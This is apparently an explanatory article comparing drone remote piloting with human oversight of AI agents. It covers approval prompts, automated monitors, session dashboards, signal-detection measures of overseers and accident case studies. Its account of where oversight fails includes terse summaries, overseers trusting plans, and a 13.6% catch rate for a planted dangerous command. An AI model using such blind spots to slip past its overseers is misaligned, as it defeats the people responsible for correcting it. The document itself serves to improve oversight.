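# Overseeing AI agents through logs, dashboards and summaries: evidence from remote drone operation

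## How people supervise drones and AI agents through screens

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. Its remote pilot flies or supervises it from a ground station and knows the aircraft only through instruments and a camera picture. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a code editor. People who hand work to an agent are in a similar position. They seldom watch the agent act on each file or web page, and they judge the work from a record, a status line or a closing summary. Remote pilots and people who use agents both depend on a mediated interface, a display through which a person sees and directs a machine that they cannot observe directly.

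Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, procedures and each other, took up remote piloting partly because of its accident record. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter written at NASA's Ames Research Center, Hobbs attributes part of the difference to uncertified components and missing backup systems, and part to designers who gave too little thought to the pilot. Experiments on people overseeing AI agents are much newer, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

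### The remote pilot station

*Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, uses three terms that recur in this research. The remote pilot station holds the equipment for piloting the aircraft. The command and control link is the data connection between the station and the aircraft. A handover is a transfer of control from one station to another, and a long flight may include several.

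A large military drone typically has a pilot and a sensor operator, who points the camera and other instruments. Technicians and maintenance staff may work in the same room, which Hobbs compares to an industrial control room or an office. The crew's screens show the video feed and telemetry, which is data the aircraft transmits, such as its altitude, speed and engine state. Many control stations use ordinary monitors, keyboards and pull-down menus. When air traffic control asked the pilot of NASA's Ikhana drone to highlight the aircraft on radar, the pilot had to work through seven menu steps with a trackball, compared with one step in a crewed aircraft.

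The radio link adds delay. A command takes about a tenth of a second to reach an aircraft near a ground antenna, and the round trip through a satellite can take a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can impair tasks that require continuous steering, and sometimes the link fails. Nearly all these aircraft therefore have some automation, including an autopilot that holds course and altitude. They also have a lost-link procedure, a stored plan to follow if contact is lost. The pilot has to keep that plan current, in some operations by updating it as often as every ten minutes, because a plan that was safe at takeoff may later send the aircraft into a hillside.

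A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice building up on the windshield. A remote pilot gets this information only if a sensor picks it up and a display presents it. The camera's field of view may be as narrow as a "soda straw", which removes the peripheral vision that a cockpit window provides. One pilot told Hobbs's research group about an aircraft with a stuck throttle that should have levelled off at a set altitude. In a cockpit, the pilot would have felt the aircraft level off. At the station, the pilot had only digital gauges and a delayed link, and did not notice the failure until the aircraft was 300 feet too high. Missing these cues makes it harder to maintain situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

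### What the overseer of an AI agent sees

The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what an AI agent does wrong. The overseer's fullest source of information is usually the trace, a record of the agent's steps, including its actions, stated reasons, screenshots and tool results. A coding agent's trace is mostly text: commands, their output and file changes. An agent that operates a web browser also leaves screenshots, and some products show the browser window live.

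Few people read whole traces when several agents are running. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a dashboard in its coding agent, Claude Code, with one row per session. The dashboard groups sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", and each row has a one-line summary. While an agent works, the software refreshes that line from the session's recent output, at most once every 15 seconds. A small language model writes a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during a long one. The user can open a panel with the latest output or the agent's pending question, and from there the full transcript. Anthropic says the panel is enough most of the time.

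An agent can pass a side task to a helper agent, which returns only a summary. Anthropic recommends this when search results or logs would otherwise flood the main conversation. The dashboard has no separate rows for these helpers, so a detail from a helper's work may have to be included in two successive summaries before it reaches the overseer's screen.

An approval prompt is a request for the overseer to allow or refuse an agent's action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have by default replaced the prompts with an automated monitor, software that inspects each action and blocks some. The prompts return if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends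 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

| Remote piloting | Overseeing an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Flight plan and commands | Task description and follow-up messages |
| Autopilot | The agent's own choice and execution of steps |
| Video feed | Live browser view or screenshots |
| Telemetry | Actions and tool results in the trace |
| Status lights and alarms | Session states and one-line summaries |
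| Link delay | Time between an action and the overseer's reading of it |
| Confirmation before a drastic command, such as ending the flight | Approval prompt |
| Console for several aircraft | Dashboard of parallel sessions |

The pairs match only in function. Telemetry comes from instruments, while a summary is a language model's account of what happened and can be wrong in ways that an altimeter cannot. However, an agent's overseer can usually open the files and transcripts behind a summary quickly to check it, an option the remote pilot lacks.

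### Supervisory control

Engineers call the division of labor in both columns supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation executes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied it in remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The term comes from the way managers work with staff, as *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager.

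Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict one, the computer acts on the environment, senses the result and adjusts without waiting for the person. An autopilot holding an altitude fits this definition, as does a coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and edits the code again. The broad definition also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that expands a short command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through it.

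The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps:

1. planning the task,
2. instructing the computer,
3. monitoring the execution and making small adjustments,
4. intervening when necessary,
5. learning from the experience in order to plan better.

Supervisors alternate quickly between monitoring and adjusting, but they apply what they learn to planning only at long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction helps when interpreting experiments, because a person may notice that something is wrong and still misjudge what it is.

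No supervisor can follow every event in such a system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted displays to show all the information a decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, to flag conditions that need attention, and to suggest what to do. Leaving out the rest is hard to do safely because a designer can select the right facts for a decision they foresaw, but an unforeseen failure may show only in the facts they left out. The same problem arises when a model condenses an hour of an agent's work into one line.

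### Watching, approving and reviewing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. It separates real-time oversight, which stops or corrects single outputs before harm occurs, from slower work such as retraining a system after its results have drifted. At the 2025 seminar behind that paper, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden divided human involvement more finely, into categories that include approving an output, monitoring with the option to intervene, and examining an output after someone has contested it (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). A similar division helps in comparing drones with agents, because these three activities put different demands on the person.

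A supervisor who watches live follows the work as it happens and can stop it. The supervisor gets no prompt when a decision is due, and noticing a problem late can be as bad as missing it. Remote pilots spend much of their time watching this way, often for hours, which exposes them to the vigilance decrement, the tendency to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer one watches.

When an overseer approves actions one at a time, the software pauses the agent until the overseer responds, so the request is hard to miss. But each request covers only one step, and a command that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous because of what the agent did ten steps earlier.

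Reviewing an agent's finished work removes the time pressure and lets the reviewer see the whole trace and the result. But by then the agent may already have deleted data or sent a message. The reviewer also has to find silent defects, which are errors that cause no failed check or other visible sign.

How people behave in one of these activities is a poor guide to how they behave in another. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. A plan contains more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, but it does show that approval rates depend on what people are asked to approve. People also move between the activities. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each step but interrupt it more often, according to *AI agent autonomy rises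 as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a Digital Watch news report on the company's usage data. Counting only approvals would make this look like a loss of oversight, although users had shifted some of their effort to watching.

### Measuring detection

All three activities require a person to pick out anomalies, whether or not anything flags them. An anomaly is an event or action that departs from what the overseer intended or from safe operation. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception and memory, provides measures of how people do this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight because it separates sensitivity from the criterion, which a simple accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells anomalies from normal events.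 The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting an anomaly; Langer and colleagues call the tendency to report "response bias".

Each judgment has one of four outcomes. A hit is an anomaly that the observer notices, and a miss is one that the observer overlooks. A false alarm is a normal event that the observer wrongly treats as an anomaly, and a correct pass is a normal event that the observer lets through. The hit rate H is the share of anomalies noticed, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of normal events wrongly reported. The standard formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work, are:

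d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell anomalies from normal events. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report anomalies, and a negative c means the observer reports them readily. The formulas assume that the observer's evidence follows a normal curve for each kind of event, and that the two curves are equally wide.

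Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are anomalies. The prevalence, the share of inspected items that are anomalies, is 1%. Four hypothetical overseers might perform as follows.

| Overseer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99.0% | – | – |
| Reluctant to object | 5 | 5 | 17 | 973 | 97.8% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
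| Readier to object | 8 | 2 | 99 | 891 | 89.9% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Objects to half of everything normal | 8 | 2 | 495 | 495 | 50.3% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

For the overseer who flags actions more readily, H is 8/10 and F is 99/990, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. An overseer who approves everything catches nothing but has the highest percent correct, 99%, because 99% of the actions are normal.

The two middle overseers distinguish anomalies from normal work equally well and differ only in how much evidence they need before objecting. The one who objects more readily catches three more anomalies but raises 82 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 27 false alarms. Counting only hits misleads in the opposite direction from percent correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. The last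 overseer, for example, gets as many hits as the readier one, but does so by objecting to half of all normal work.

The chance that an objection is right also depends on prevalence, the share of actions that are anomalies. Neither formula includes it. Of the 107 objections from the overseer who objects more readily, 8, or about 7%, concern real anomalies. If half of the 1,000 actions were anomalies and this overseer's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 400 of 450 objections would be right, or 89%. An experiment that plants many errors in a short session can therefore make an overseer's objections look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary work.

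Rare anomalies also make sensitivity hard to estimate. The first row has no d′ because the function z has no finite value at 0 or 1. A common correction adds one half to the count of hits or false alarms and one to the corresponding total. In that row, it gives a d′ of about 1.6 to someone who has shown no ability to discriminate, only because the numbers of anomalies (10) and normal actions (990) differ. A reliable estimate requires more anomalies than one short session usually contains.

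Published results often give only one of the two rates needed to calculate d′ and c. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a hit rate of 13.6%. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, so the result does not show whether they failed to recognize the danger or were unwilling to object. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would mean they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly reluctant to refuse.

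## Situation awareness when the machine is out of sight

A low hit rate shows that an overseer misses anomalies, but not why. Human factors researchers often look for the reason in the overseer's situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perception, comprehension and projection. Cuevas and Aguiar (2017) use this definition in their study of drone crews, *Assessing Situation Awareness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*.

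Perception is taking in the relevant facts, such as that an aircraft is losing altitude and its engine is producing no torque. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean together, here that the engine has stopped. Projection is predicting what will happen next, such as the aircraft sinking behind a ridge and losing radio contact. A pilot who sees the altitude falling but blames a faulty display has perceived the problem without understanding it, and will probably predict the wrong outcome.

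Situation awareness is distinct from workload, attention and trust, although each affects the others. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity, and a pilot with almost nothing to do may still not know that an engine has failed. Attention is the mental capacity a person directs at something, and a person can look at a gauge without understanding it. Trust is a willingness to rely on the machine, which a person may have whether or not they know what it is doing.

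### Measuring awareness

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know during a task. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness. A remote pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether the fuel is sufficient for the return flight, and predict where the aircraft will be in five minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's data.

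Freezing the task to ask questions has drawbacks. A pilot who looks up a number only when it matters may fail a question about it, and pilots can learn from the questions what to watch for afterwards. Cuevas and Aguiar argue that measures for fast-moving operations should not disrupt the task. They tested a checklist of observable behavior on eight two-person crews, who flew a simulated harbor surveillance mission and had to handle an emergency such as an engine failure. Trained observers recorded whether each crew took steps such as cross-checking information and updating its emergency route. Scores for problem solving averaged 28% and ranged from 0% to 75%.

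The checklist distinguished between crews, but it rests on the assumption that good actions come from good awareness. A crew may do the right thing out of habit, or understand the problem but act too late. Eight crews are also too few to show whether the scores predict safe flying.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier than using either method, but it gives weaker evidence. Someone who has missed an anomaly does not know it, and so has no reason to give a low rating. One common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, also asks about demands on attention, so its score mixes awareness with workload. Self-ratings are more useful as a measure of confidence, which researchers can compare with what the person knew.

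### Who has to know what about whom

A single score does not show which knowledge is missing. In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (2006), Drury, Riek and Rackliffe divided awareness according to who needs to know what about whom. They drew on observations of and interviews with operators of the Desert Hawk, a small US military surveillance drone. Their scheme covers:

- what people know about the aircraft, such as its position, condition and next maneuver,
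- what people know about each other, such as who is in control,
- what information the aircraft has about people's commands and the limits they have set,
- what information several aircraft have about each other,
- how well people understand the mission as a whole.

The requirements differ by role. An air traffic controller may not need to know a drone's engine temperature, but must know where the drone will go if its radio link fails. A designer can use the scheme to check whether each person's display shows what that person needs to know, which is more specific than asking whether "the crew" had good awareness.

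### What accident records show

US military accident records are the largest early source on how often such knowledge fails. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2004) assigned each accident to one or more broad categories, including human factors, maintenance and aircraft failure. Williams then divided the human-factors accidents by issue, such as display design, alarms or procedural errors.

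| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing by an external pilot (7) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | Four issues tied, with 2 accidents each |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing (46) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural error (6) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | Mission planning (1) |

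Most of the human-factors accidents in this table have little to do with screens. An external pilot stands near the landing area and lands the Hunter and the Pioneer by watching the aircraft directly. When the aircraft flies toward the pilot, left and right on the controls are reversed from the pilot's point of view, and this contributed to many of the crashes.

Fewer of the accidents bear on mediated interfaces. In those that do, Williams found that crews commonly lacked information about what they or their colleagues had commanded the aircraft to do. A Hunter crew did not know that someone on the ground had switched off the autopilot, because no display showed it. A Global Hawk ran off the runway after its crew ordered it to taxi, unaware that a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into its plan.

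Later studies mostly used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four layers: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organization. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) applied a version of it to 221 US military mishaps from 1994 to 2003. According to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review focused on civilian operations, they found that skill and decision errors were the most frequent unsafe acts in the Air Force, while rule violations were much more prominent in the Army. They also found that organizational failures, far removed from the crash itself, predominated.

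Estimates of how often poor situation awareness contributes to drone accidents and incidents vary widely. The review cites one analysis of US civilian reports that attributed 13 of 274 occurrences (4.7%) to situation awareness. It also cites a military study, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, which linked awareness problems arising from perception to more than half of 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents. These figures are hard to compare because military investigators produce detailed reports, while civilian databases contain few full investigations and often rely on pilots to report their own accidents. Civilian drones are also often small aircraft that one pilot keeps in sight.

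Analysts can reach opposite conclusions even about the same aircraft in the same years. Williams found human factors in 8 of 12 serious Predator accidents up to the end of 2003. An Air Force study described by FlightGlobal attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2003 to mechanical failure. If Williams's 12 accidents were all among those 15, at least five were classed as mechanical in the Air Force study and as human factors in Williams's. Both counts may be correct by their own rules, because Williams's categories could overlap, for example when an engine failed and the display did not make this clear.

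The Air Force study attributed 12 of the 15 most costly Predator crashes in 2004 to 2006 to human factors, a reversal of the earlier pattern. But the overall mishap rate had fallen, and the human share of accidents rises when engines become more reliable, even if pilots make no more errors than before.

Such classifications can identify recurring problems worth investigating, but they cannot show how likely a given display or practice is to cause a crash, because they leave out the flights on which the same conditions did no harm. Many of Williams's sources were also one-sentence summaries, which Williams classified partly by personal judgment. "Loss of situation awareness" calls for particular caution when it is listed as a cause, because an analyst who already knows what the crew missed may use the phrase only to restate that they missed it.

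### The Nogales crash

A full investigation of one accident can show how awareness failed, which a count of accidents cannot. On April 25, 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection drone, a Predator B, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from interviews and recorded telemetry.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position kept the fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the middle position locked the iris of the camera, and operators normally left the lever there. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the following sequence:

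1. The pilot took over at 03:00 after a briefing that the pilot described as normal. Soon afterwards a screen on the pilot's console went blank, then returned with frozen data. A log at the station recorded 16 such lockups in less than five months.
2. The pilot decided to transfer control to the camera console, and the camera operator left the seat. The checklist called for a pilot at each console and for matching the levers before the transfer. The pilot was in a hurry and did neither.
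3. Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. Its lever was still in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed.
4. An engine-out warning appeared on one of the console's displays four seconds later. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why.
5. The pilot believed that the second console had frozen too. The crew shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, expecting the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and circle until they regained contact.
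6. Without an engine, the aircraft glided below the line of sight of the station's antenna. It hit the ground at about 03:50.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that the aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. According to the letter, the warning did not help partly because the camera console, unlike the pilot's usual one, did not normally show engine data on its main display. Camera operators do not need that data. The engine-out warning was on a crowded lower display among several others, in no order of urgency. Every fault also set off the same tone, which the station's technician took for the loss of a satellite link.

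The pilot perceived the descent but misunderstood it, so expected a climb that the aircraft could not make. The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly recognized the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine, but shutting down the transmitter removed that chance. The aircraft had already switched off its backup satellite link to save battery power, and its automatic restart would not work without that link.

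The pilot needed to know the position of a lever within reach on the console, not something about the distant aircraft. An instructor who entered the station shortly after the engine shut down saw that the levers were in the wrong position. Air traffic controllers also wrongly expected the drone to follow its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet. Another pilot had set the initial lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet before the flight, and pilots did not understand what that setting would do. Even with the engine running, the aircraft might not have gone where people expected.

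The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who had to be present for this pilot to fly. It also recommended changes to the controls, the alarms and the lost-link routes. The causes investigators find depend partly on how far back from the crash they look. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, applied HFACS to the same accident and identified underlying errors that the NTSB report had not addressed.

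### Handovers

The danger of mismatched levers was known before the Nogales crash. In 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone shut down when control passed to a station whose fuel switch was in the wrong position. The crew had enough altitude to restart it. Williams described the incident in December 2004, 16 months before the crash.

Other handovers had ended in crashes. One Predator crew did the checklist steps in the wrong order and switched off the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived into the ground. A Shadow crew sent a command to stop the engine of a drone that had been damaged in landing, but the drone's broken antenna did not receive it. The command stayed active in the station's software. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its landing approach, the software sent the command to that aircraft, and it crashed as well. In *Human Factors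 Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006), Williams treats transfers of control as one of three main types of flight-control problem in drones.

Shively and colleagues say that a safe handover requires the two stations to have the same settings and the two crews to share an understanding of the situation. The 03:00 briefing at Nogales was meant to provide that shared understanding, but the transfer half an hour later failed because the stations had different settings. On a long flight, each handover adds to the risk. Shively and colleagues suggest that a receiving crew could confirm it has control with a visible test, such as switching the aircraft's lights on and off.

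The evidence that handovers are risky comes mainly from individual accidents. Without a count of the handovers that went well, we cannot say how much more dangerous a handover is than an ordinary hour of flight. The accidents do show that a crew can inherit a command or setting that its displays do not make clear.

### Awareness of an agent's work

For someone overseeing an AI agent, perception means knowing what the agent has done, such as which files it changed and which tests it ran. Comprehension means knowing how those actions affected the program or account, and whether they serve the task. Projection means anticipating the agent's next steps. This is harder than predicting where an aircraft will be in a minute, which depends largely on its current speed and heading, because an agent may take any step its tools and permissions allow.

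Overseers also need to know the state of their own controls, including the permissions and standing instructions in force. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found large differences in how much developers knew about these. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Some participants spent a long time on configuration, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings. A third used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model.

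Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Participants rarely watched. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning as it worked, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect participants rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Experienced Claude Code users' more frequent interruptions do not contradict the finding that people rarely watch, since a person can stop a run just because it is taking too long.

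Developers did not always understand an agent's code after reviewing it. One spent a long time changing a font size because an agent had written the code and the developer understood it only superficially. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and judging that the code "looked legit". Several participants took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct, but noted that this depends on the quality of the tests.

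Many relied on the agent's plan for projection and later for review. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actual work, citing five of the 17 participants. One said that only the plan and the end result mattered, not what the agent did in between. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and choose something else. This developer responded by writing more detailed specifications and breaking the work into tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

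A detailed plan leaves an agent fewer decisions to make and gives the overseer something to compare with the trace. But it describes intended work, as the lost-link procedure did at Nogales, and an overseer who reads only the plan will not see where the agent departed from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare plans with what agents did, so their study does not show how often relying on plans leads overseers to miss errors. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People who give agents longer tasks may also oversee them differently.

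Interviews reveal what developers say they do, but not how much they know about a running agent. Experimenters could measure this knowledge by adapting SAGAT. They would pause the agent, hide the trace, and ask the overseer which files the agent had changed, why, and what it would do next. They could then check the first answer against the trace and the last against what the agent does when it resumes.

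## Errors that enter between the event and the display

An overseer who fails a test like this may have been paying full attention, because the display may never have shown the answer. Three kinds of error can enter between an event and a person's understanding of it:

- omission, when the display leaves the fact out,
- distortion, when the display shows something false,
- misreading, when the display shows the fact and the viewer overlooks it or takes it for something else.

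All three occurred at Nogales. The main display on the camera console left out engine data, the pilot's own console froze and kept showing old values, and the pilot saw the aircraft descending but put this down to another frozen console.

Training or a second viewer can reduce misreading, but neither can recover a fact that no display shows. If the display looks the same with and without an anomaly, the overseer cannot detect that anomaly better than chance (d′ = 0). Objecting more often then raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by the same amount. In practice, omission and misreading overlap, because a blurred picture leaves out detail and the viewer guesses what is missing.

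### What a video feed leaves out

A narrow field of view causes what the human factors researcher David Woods calls the keyhole effect. Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) apply the idea to remote robots in *Envisioning Human-Robot Coordination in Future Operations*. Without peripheral vision, the viewer loses the cues, such as movement at the edge of sight, that normally show people where to look next. The viewer can miss events outside the frame and has to piece together the layout of the area from a series of small views.

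In *Restricting the Field of View*, Alfano and Michel (1990) had participants walk a path, reach for objects and learn the layout of a room while wearing goggles that limited their vision to between 9 and 60 degrees. Every restriction impaired performance to some extent, and the 9- and 14-degree goggles impaired it most. The participants could still turn their heads, which is quicker than steering a camera over a radio link. Engineers have tried to counter the keyhole effect with image mosaics, which join recent frames into a wider picture, and with overlays that add map information.

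Zooming out widens the view but spreads the same pixels over more ground. In *Analysis of Image Forming Systems* (1958), Johnson measured how much detail people needed to make out scale models of military targets. He counted the line pairs, each one dark and one light line, across the target's narrowest dimension. A digital picture needs at least two pixels for each pair. The table applies Johnson's figures to a person who is half a meter wide when seen from above, in a picture 640 pixels wide.

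| Task | Line pairs for a 50% success rate | Pixels across the person | Width of ground in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that something is there | 1.0 | 2 | 160 m |
| Recognizing what type of thing it is | 4.0 | 8 | 40 m |
| Identifying it more exactly | 6.4 | 13 | 25 m |

Going from detection to identification shrinks the visible area about 41-fold. A camera operator who zooms in to see what one person is carrying therefore loses sight of most of the surroundings. A rifle or a bag is much narrower than a person, so it needs an even closer view.

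At a frame rate of 15 pictures per second, a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour moves about 0.9 meters between frames. At 5 frames per second, it moves 2.8 meters. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) covered more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames per second in many tasks, for both control and perception. Performance at about 10 was worse but often acceptable. Viewers' opinions of picture quality suggested that even 5 could be tolerable, so viewers may be satisfied with a frame rate that impairs their performance.

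The radio link's limited capacity forces a tradeoff between frame rate and resolution. At the same level of compression, a link that carries 30 frames per second could instead carry 15 with twice as many pixels in each. The better choice depends on the task, since more frames are useful for watching a moving car and more pixels are useful for looking at a parked one.

Transmission delay is a form of distortion, because the screen presents a past state as the current one. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people move a cursor to targets on a screen under different delays. At 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and the error rate rose by 214%. When the delay exceeds about a second, operators tend to make a small movement and wait for the result before making another, according to *Human Performance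 Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007). Someone who only watches has less trouble with delay, provided they remember that what they see may have moved since. A car traveling at 50 km/h, for example, covers about 14 meters during a one-second delay.

Most of these experiments measured pointing, steering, walking or finding a known kind of target. A drone crew often has the harder task of judging who the people on the screen are and what they intend.

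### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation, which reported the same year. The *Los Angeles Times* later obtained transcripts of the crew's conversations, which Cloud (2011) describes in *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy*.

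American special forces soldiers had landed near a village in the area, and the crew was trying to work out whether the vehicles threatened them. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the video and typed their observations into a chat. The crew read the chat, watched the same video and reported to the soldiers by radio. The soldiers' commander relied on those reports when deciding to request the strike.

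Before dawn, a screener reported at least one child near a vehicle. The camera operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and a crew member complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. The crew had been looking for rifles, and could not tell whether a warm spot on one man was a weapon or heat from where he had been sitting. In signal detection terms, the crew had a stricter criterion for children than for weapons.

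The convoy then stopped and the men got out to pray. The crew took this as confirmation that they were Taliban. But ordinary Afghan travelers also pray at dawn, and an observation that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't favor either. Later the vehicles turned away from the soldiers, which should have counted against an attack, but the Americans interpreted the turn as an attempt to outflank them.

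About two hours after the first mention of a child, the pilot radioed that the screeners counted 21 military-age men, no women and two possible children. A soldier asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew answered that they were adolescents, probably in their early teens. The vehicles were carrying women and small children. An overhead camera cannot show people who stay inside a car, so "no women" could only mean that the screeners had not identified any, but the pilot's wording made it sound like a fact about the convoy.

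McHale concluded that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The investigation blamed inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew, who had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed command posts that had failed to analyze the available evidence and pass it on. The display had shown some evidence of children, but it became weaker as people passed it along.

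### The Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a car in a Kabul courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. Surveillance drones had followed the car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

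Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and presented his findings in November 2021, but the full report is classified. *The New York Times* had already reconstructed Ahmadi's day from interviews and security camera footage (Aikins and colleagues, 2021, *Times Investigation*). Together, these accounts let us compare what the drones recorded with how the military interpreted it.

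| On the video | Interpretation during the operation | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Toyota Corolla | The car that intelligence reports had linked to an attack | An aid worker's car |
| Men handing over a black bag | A bag like the one used in the airport bombing | A computer bag |
| Men loading heavy containers | Possible explosives | Containers of water |
| A child near the car, about two minutes before the launch | Nobody noticed | A child |

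The containers show how much depends on a second point of view. A security camera at Ahmadi's office recorded him and a colleague filling them with water from a hose. Viewers watching from above could see people lifting something heavy but had to infer what it contained. White Corollas are also very common in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence report was weak evidence.

Expectation also affected how the military interpreted the result. US Central Command first announced that it had hit its target and that large secondary explosions showed the car had contained explosives. Investigators found no bomb, and officials later thought that a gas or fuel tank had probably caused the second blast. The blast had seemed to confirm that the strike was a success, when it could have exposed the mistake.

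Said attributed the strike to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Confirmation bias differs from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output or actions despite evidence against them. In both strikes, people trusted their own explanation, and no automated system had identified the targets.

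### The limits of hindsight

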